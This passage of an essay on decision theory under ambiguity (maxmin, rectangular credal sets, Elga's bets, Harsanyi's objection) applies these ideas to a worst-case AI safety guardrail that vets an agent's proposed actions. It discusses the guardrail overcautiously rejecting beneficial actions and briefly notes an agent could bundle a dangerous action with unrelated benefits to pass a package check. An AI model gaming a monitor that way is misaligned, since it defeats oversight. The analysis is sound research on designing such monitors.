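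Hill proves that if the investor knows exactly which report will come, consistency requires a credal set that is rectangular for that report. The investor then doesn't make the Ellsberg choices. Hill takes the proof as a new justification for rectangular sets, because it shows they are the right beliefs for someone who knows what they are going to learn.

Hill applies the same reasoning to the refusal of information. Accepting information changes what a person expects to learn, and Hill argues that it can therefore change their present beliefs, much as buying insurance can change the probability of damage. The person should judge each option by the beliefs they would hold after choosing it. Under this rule, consistent people refuse information only when it has an opportunity cost, meaning that accepting it would stop them from learning something else they expected to learn. An investor who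 expects to hear whether the drug's performance is regular may refuse to hear whether it is bad if accepting means losing the first report, but would accept if they could have both.

This is hard to apply to the urn, where the facts are fixed. Suppose K gives black a probability of exactly 1/3 and is rectangular for news about yellow. Then every probability of "not yellow" in K, multiplied by every probability of black given "not yellow", must equal 1/3, so each can have only one value and no ambiguity remains. An agent that agrees to hear whether the ball is yellow must therefore either settle on a definite share of red balls or stop believing that 30 balls are black. Similarly, when Hill's investor gives up one report for the other, the probability of regular performance changes from a known 1/3 to anything between 2/15 and 4/5, although agreeing to hear a report is no evidence about the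 drug.

Hill's solution is also less available to guardrail designers than to an investor, because designers often decide what the guardrail will observe and when. To the extent that they do, Hill's argument leads back to rectangular sets, which give a risk of 0.19 for the plan with two disputed steps.

### What a step-by-step guardrail does

The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues picks the worst plausible model afresh at each step. It has no plan to keep to, gives no value to branches that didn't happen and doesn't account for its own later verdicts. As long as η is low enough to keep every model in the set, its single-step bounds equal those of the rectangular hull. In effect it uses only half of the first repair, because it never works backwards to a bound for the whole plan.

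With c = 0.15, the guardrail would find a bound of 0.10 for step one of the two-step plan and permit the step. If no harm followed, it would find 0.10 again for step two and permit that too. This happens to fit the original models, under which the whole plan has a risk of 0.10. But the guardrail would do the same if both steps were dangerous under both models, and the plan's risk would then be 0.19.

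Designers could complete the repair by calculating the bound for the whole plan backwards from its last step. Epstein and Schneider's construction works with any one-step predictions, so the guardrail could still reselect its plausible models after each observation, provided that the designers could work out in advance which models it would select in each case. The present bound for the plan would then be a weighted average of the bounds after each possible observation. The later bounds therefore could not all be higher than the present one, whereas in dilation they are.

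Even with rectangularity, the guardrail could still stop a plan halfway, because bad news can push the bound for the remaining steps above the fixed threshold c. The same can happen with a guardrail that averages its models. Rectangularity keeps the ranking of plans stable, but the guardrail would benefit from this only if it compared continuing with stopping. For a half-finished surgical operation, that means estimating the harm from leaving the patient as they are.

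## Is ambiguity aversion coherent?

Plans reverse only when new evidence arrives between choices, but some objections to ambiguity aversion apply even if nobody learns anything. Critics say that an ambiguity-averse agent may turn down free money. They also say that a credal set makes no visible difference to behaviour, isn't really a belief, and gives one improbable model too much influence.

### Turning down free money

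Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational agent would have a single probability for an event, even when the evidence seems too strange to support one. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers would give a range, such as 10% to 80%, for the probability that the next object is toothpaste. Elga argues for a single number using two bets on an event H, such as rain tomorrow.

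| Bet | If H | If not H |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Someone offers you bet A and, as soon as you have decided, bet B. You know all this in advance, your opinion about H stays the same throughout, and you care only about money. If you accept both bets, you gain $5 whatever the weather. The argument then runs:

1. A perfectly rational agent accepts at least one bet, since refusing both is certain to leave it $5 worse off than accepting both.
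2. An agent with a single probability always does this. Bet A has a positive expected value if H is less than 60% likely and bet B if H is more than 40% likely, so at least one of them is always attractive.
3. No acceptable rule for choosing with a range of probabilities forbids refusing both.
4. So a perfectly rational agent has single probabilities.

Elga defends the third premise by objecting to each candidate. Betting according to the midpoint of your range, 45%, would mean valuing a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45, which is as fishy as calling toothpaste exactly 45% likely. Refusing bet A shouldn't narrow your range to between 60% and 80%, and so lead you to accept bet B, because your refusal is no evidence about rain. Elga also objects to planning to accept bet B whenever you refuse bet A, because the refusal makes no difference to what you can now win or lose on bet B.

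Elga also listed maxmin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets. That is true if the agent looks at each bet alone, because with a range of 10% to 80% the lowest expected value is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. But the agent knows that bet B is coming, and it cares about its total winnings. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the calculation:

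| | Lowest expected total if it accepts B | Lowest expected total if it refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting A | $5 | −$5 |
| After refusing A | −$7.50 | $0 |

The agent can see that if it accepts A it will also accept B, which guarantees it $5, and that if it refuses A it will also refuse B. It therefore accepts both. Sahlin and Weirich defend maxmin against Elga's objection in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the objection doesn't apply to maxmin. Elga adds that maxmin has other surprising consequences, such as leading an agent to pay to avoid information.

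Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a maxmin agent accepts at least one of the two bets whatever its credal set, provided it remembers its first choice and can predict its second. If the lowest probability of H is above 40%, bet B is attractive under every distribution, so an agent that had refused A would accept B. If the lowest probability is 40% or less, refusing A has a worst-case expected value of $0 at best, while accepting A has one of at least $5 because the agent can always add B, so the agent accepts A.

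More permissive rules do worse. Chandler shows that E-admissibility and maximality both allow an agent to refuse both bets, and Bewley's inertia rule requires it to. Bet B changes the agent's expected winnings by the same amount whether or not it holds bet A. That change is a gain under some distributions and a loss under others, so the agent refuses bet B, and it refuses bet A for the same reason. Giving up completeness kept Bewley's agent from reversing its plans, but here it costs the agent $5 by leading it to refuse both bets.

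Mahtani thinks that the defence of maxmin misdescribes people with imprecise opinions. Someone offered a ticket worth $1 if it rains in London on some distant New Year's Day might agree to pay 45 cents for it now and refuse in five minutes, with the same evidence and tastes. Someone who wavers like this can't predict what they will do about bet B, and the defence depends on that prediction. This is a fair point about people, but software that computes the same bound from the same data doesn't waver, so a maxmin agent built by engineers could make the prediction. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, tries to avoid the problem differently, by treating imprecise probabilities as a case of vagueness.

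The step-by-step guardrail is harder to defend than maxmin because, unlike maxmin, it evaluates each proposal alone. Suppose five models have equal weight and an AI agent proposes five actions. Each action has a 0.20 chance of harm under a different one of the models and no risk under the other four. Every worst-case bound is 0.20, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 rejects all five.

With utilities of 1 for the benefit and −19 for the harm, each action has an expected utility of −3 under the model in which it is risky and 1 under the others. If the utilities of separate actions add up, permitting all five has an expected utility of 4 − 3 = 1 under every plausible model, while rejecting them all, as the guardrail did, has 0. A maxmin agent that knew all five proposals were coming would permit them. A guardrail that averaged over the models would assign each action a risk of 0.04 and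 would also permit them.

This is milder than Elga's case, since one of the permitted actions might still do harm. Checking whole packages is also risky, because an agent could bundle a dangerous action with enough unrelated benefits to make the total look good.

### Would a single prior do just as well?

In the 1940s Abraham Wald, the statistician behind the minimax criterion, proved the complete class theorem. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good under every model and better under at least one. According to the theorem, if there are finitely many models and options, and plans can choose options at random, every undominated plan is optimal for some prior, meaning some weighting of the models.

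With two models, a graph shows why. Each plan is a point, with its risk under model 1 on the horizontal axis and its risk under model 2 on the vertical axis. Coin tosses can mix any two plans, so the points fill a region without dents or holes. If nothing dominates a plan, no point in the region lies below and to the left of that plan's point. A straight line can therefore pass through the point with the rest of the region on or above it, and the line's slope gives the weights.

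In the two-drug example, tossing a fair coin lowered the worst-case bound from 0.10 to 0.05. Drug a is the dangerous one under model 1, so if that model has weight w, the average risk is 0.10w for drug a and 0.10(1 − w) for drug b. At w = ½ both risks are 0.05, so a Bayesian with that prior is indifferent between the drugs, and tossing the coin is also optimal. At any other weight, one drug has an average risk below 0.05. The even split is therefore the least favourable prior, meaning the prior under which the lowest achievable average risk is highest. In general, the plan with the lowest worst-case risk is optimal for the least favourable prior, as long as the agent may randomise.

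This suggests an argument that the credal set is idle:

1. A rational agent carries out the plan that looks best in advance, coin tosses included.
2. Whatever plan an ambiguity-averse agent chooses, some prior would lead an expected utility maximiser to choose it too.
3. So nobody who watches the agent in that problem can tell it from an expected utility maximiser.
4. The set therefore adds nothing, and designers might as well use the prior.

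In 2017, Christoph Kuzmics derived the third step from Wald's theorem for people who follow Wald's approach and can commit to a plan. Bade proved it for a wide class of preferences, including maxmin and the smooth model, and for problems where the agent receives evidence before acting.

But Bade doesn't accept the first premise as stated. A coin toss is no evidence about an urn, so it shouldn't change how anyone ranks bets on the urn. Someone who prefers the known urn to a bet on either colour from the unknown urn, but bets on black because the coin landed heads, must have changed their ranking after the toss. Bade proposes that agents keep to plans that depend on evidence but don't revise their rankings after a coin toss. Such an agent takes the known urn whichever way the coin lands, even for a slightly smaller prize, which no Bayesian would do. A guardrail that rechecks the selected drug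 after the toss and rejects it shows much the same lack of commitment.

The inference to the conclusion is also weak, because the matching prior depends on which options are available. Suppose drug b is out of stock and the alternative to drug a is drug e, which has no risk under model 1 and a risk of 0.30 under model 2.

| Options | Mixture with the best worst case | Its risk under each model | Matching weight on model 1 |
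|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a half the time | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| a and e | a three quarters of the time | 0.075 | 0.75 |

The matching weight has risen from 0.50 to 0.75, although nobody has learned anything about the models. A Bayesian with a weight of 0.50 would always choose drug a from the second pair, and one with a weight of 0.75 would always choose drug b from the first. So an observer who sees both choices and knows the evidence was the same can tell that the agent isn't maximising expected utility with a fixed prior.

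The difference disappears again if the agent makes one plan for both pairs. If each pair is equally likely to be offered, choosing b from the first and a from the second has a risk of 0.05 under either model, compared with 0.0625 for the two separate mixtures, and requires no randomization. A Bayesian with any weight between 0.50 and 0.75 would accept the same plan. If an agent planned its whole future at once and kept to the plan, all its choices would be consistent with a Bayesian's.

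A guardrail that rules on proposals one by one can make a set of decisions that no prior would justify. To reject all five actions in the earlier example, an averaging guardrail would have to give each of the five models a weight above 0.25, and the weights would then add up to more than 1. No prior works because permitting all five actions dominates rejecting them all.

Whether choices should depend on the options in this way is disputed. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown the Ellsberg choices to be rational. But he argues that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness, which depends on the context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Either way, the fourth step doesn't save designers any work, because they would have to solve the worst-case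 problem first to find the least favourable prior.

### Is the estimate a forecast?

Savage's theory separates what a person wants, which the utility function describes, from what they believe, which the probabilities describe. Al-Najjar and Weinstein deny that a credal set can take over the second role:

1. Beliefs change only in response to facts, and choices based on updated beliefs agree with the plan made in advance.
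2. If a credal set changes only in response to facts, the agent's plans can reverse. If the agent adjusts the set to prevent this, the set depends on what the agent planned and stood to gain.
3. So a credal set is not a belief in the sense that economists need.

One argument against maxmin uses a test from the game theorist Robert Aumann. It makes sense to ask an expert for advice on probabilities, but not on your tastes, and we criticise people who let their wishes influence their judgement. Maxmin comes close to wishful thinking in reverse, because the distribution it uses for an act depends on which outcome the agent dislikes.

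This matters when somebody reads a guardrail's estimate as a forecast. In the three-model example, the estimate is 0.20. If each harm puts one person in hospital, a hospital relying on that estimate would prepare 20 beds for every 100 actions of this kind, but it would need only about three if the posterior weights are right. Someone who had bet that the harm would occur, and who applied the same worst-case rule to the same three models, would put its probability at 0.01. A second safety system that adds its own margin to the 0.20 counts the caution twice.

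The objection is right about the bound but weaker against the set of plausible models. Once the designers have fixed the prior and the plausibility threshold η, the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues selects its plausible models from the data alone. What people dislike affects the result only when the guardrail takes the maximum over those models. The designers can therefore publish the average of 0.032 as the forecast, along with the range from 0.01 to 0.20, and use the bound only for the verdict. The guardrail meets the first half of premise 1 but not the second, because its plans can still reverse.

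Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replies that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's key arguments don't apply to quite a few of the newer models of ambiguity. The smooth model, for example, represents beliefs and caution separately. Its weights can give the forecast of 0.032, while the function φ raises the figure used for decisions to 0.057 at θ = 10. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that their critique covers the smooth model too, and its updating problems do remain, but the forecast and the safety margin no longer have to be the same number.

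A more basic disagreement concerns what an agent could be cautious about. If probabilities exist only in people's heads, as de Finetti held, there is no true probability for an estimate to get wrong. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prefer the mathematician Émile Borel's suggestion that the true probability of an event is the judgement shared by the best-informed people. On that view, caution about unknown odds makes sense when somebody better informed may act against you. The safety guarantee of Bengio and colleagues instead assumes that one model on the list is true, whether or not anyone knows which. A designer who accepts this assumption can be wrong about the odds even if no opponent knows them.

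### Are Savage's axioms binding?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's 2009 critique was published alongside several replies. In one of them, *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) consider the claim that all cydophines are abordites. Both words come from the title of a talk you haven't heard, and they could refer to enzymes, ancient grammar or algebra. A Bayesian must still assign the claim a probability. Fifty per cent seems neutral, but related claims about semi-cydophines and super-abordites can't all have a probability of fifty per cent as well. Gilboa and colleagues think it more rational to admit ignorance than to pick a number and insist on it.

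They argue more generally that Savage's axioms require preferences to be consistent, but not justified. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless violates no axiom, even though no number of studies will change their mind. A full account of rationality would also require beliefs to be justified, and this requirement can conflict with consistency.

Gilboa and colleagues give an example close to a guardrail's task. A health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but may cause some deaths, and nobody knows either probability. The official could invent a prior and maximise expected utility, which satisfies the axioms but would be hard to defend to a bereaved parent. They describe two common alternatives, following the default practice and comparing worst cases. They consider neither perfectly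 rational, because the first resembles a bias towards the status quo and the second violates the sure-thing principle, and they think there may be no perfectly rational choice.

They also find the axioms less compelling when a theorist has to construct the states artificially. To show that preferring the known urn in the two-urn problem violates the sure-thing principle, you need four states, each specifying a colour for both urns. The argument then depends on whether the two balls differ in colour, which nobody will ever find out because you draw from only one urn. These states also allow 16 possible bets, but only four are available. In the three-colour urn, by contrast, drawing yellow is a natural event that anyone can check. This defence therefore helps less with the three-colour choices, where the violation is clearest.

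A guardrail is more like the two urns. Each of its states has to specify what would happen if it permitted the action and if it refused, but the operators see only one of these outcomes. If the guardrail blocks the repair at the dam, nobody learns whether the repair would have caused a flood.

In *Rejoinder*, their answer to the replies, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) grant that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable. But their original paper had already pointed out that maxmin replaces one subjective prior with a subjective set of priors, which is no less arbitrary. The same objection applies to a guardrail whose designers choose η by feel. The case for admitting ignorance also depends on where the weights come from. It is persuasive for Bengio and colleagues' two tampering models, whose relative weight stays at its prior value while the record works, but much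 less so for models that a long run of data has already sorted.

### One model decides

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi attacked the maximin principle, which judges every option by its worst possible outcome, in a critique of John Rawls's theory of justice. Harsanyi imagines someone in New York who can keep a dull, badly paid job there or take a much better one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Someone who followed maximin would have to stay in New York, and for similar reasons could never cross a road. As an argument:

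1. Maximin lets the worst possibility decide, however improbable it is.
2. Almost everything worth doing has some tiny chance of ending in disaster.
3. So maximin forbids almost everything worth doing, which is irrational.

This version of the objection doesn't apply to maxmin expected utility, which takes the worst case over probability distributions, not over outcomes. Suppose the better job is worth 1, death is worth −10,000, and the chance of a crash is between one in ten million and one in a million under the plausible models. The worst-case expected utility of flying is about 0.99, so the maxmin agent takes the job.

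The objection about an improbable crash also applies to an improbable model. In the three-model example, model C alone blocks the action. If engineers removed all the danger that A and B predict, the average risk would fall from 0.032 to 0.020, but the bound would stay at 0.20.

The natural answer is to restrict the set to plausible models, so that a sufficiently improbable model has no effect. But this moves the problem to the cut-off. Suppose η is 0.05, the leading model predicts no harm, and there is one rival.

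| Weight of the rival | Harm it predicts | Average risk | Worst-case bound | Verdict at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.051 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.06 | Reject |
| 0.049 | 1 | 0.049 | 0 | Permit |

The guardrail rejects the first action and permits the second, although the second is sixteen times as dangerous on average. The smooth model uses the weights and needs no cut-off, so its assessments would not jump like this.

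How much the restriction helps also depends on how low the designers set η. At 0.05, very improbable models can't block an action, but the safety guarantee may need a much lower setting. If η is five in a hundred million, which is roughly the limit for a true model that takes 20 bits to describe, a model with a weight of one in ten million can still block an action, and Harsanyi's complaint applies almost in full.
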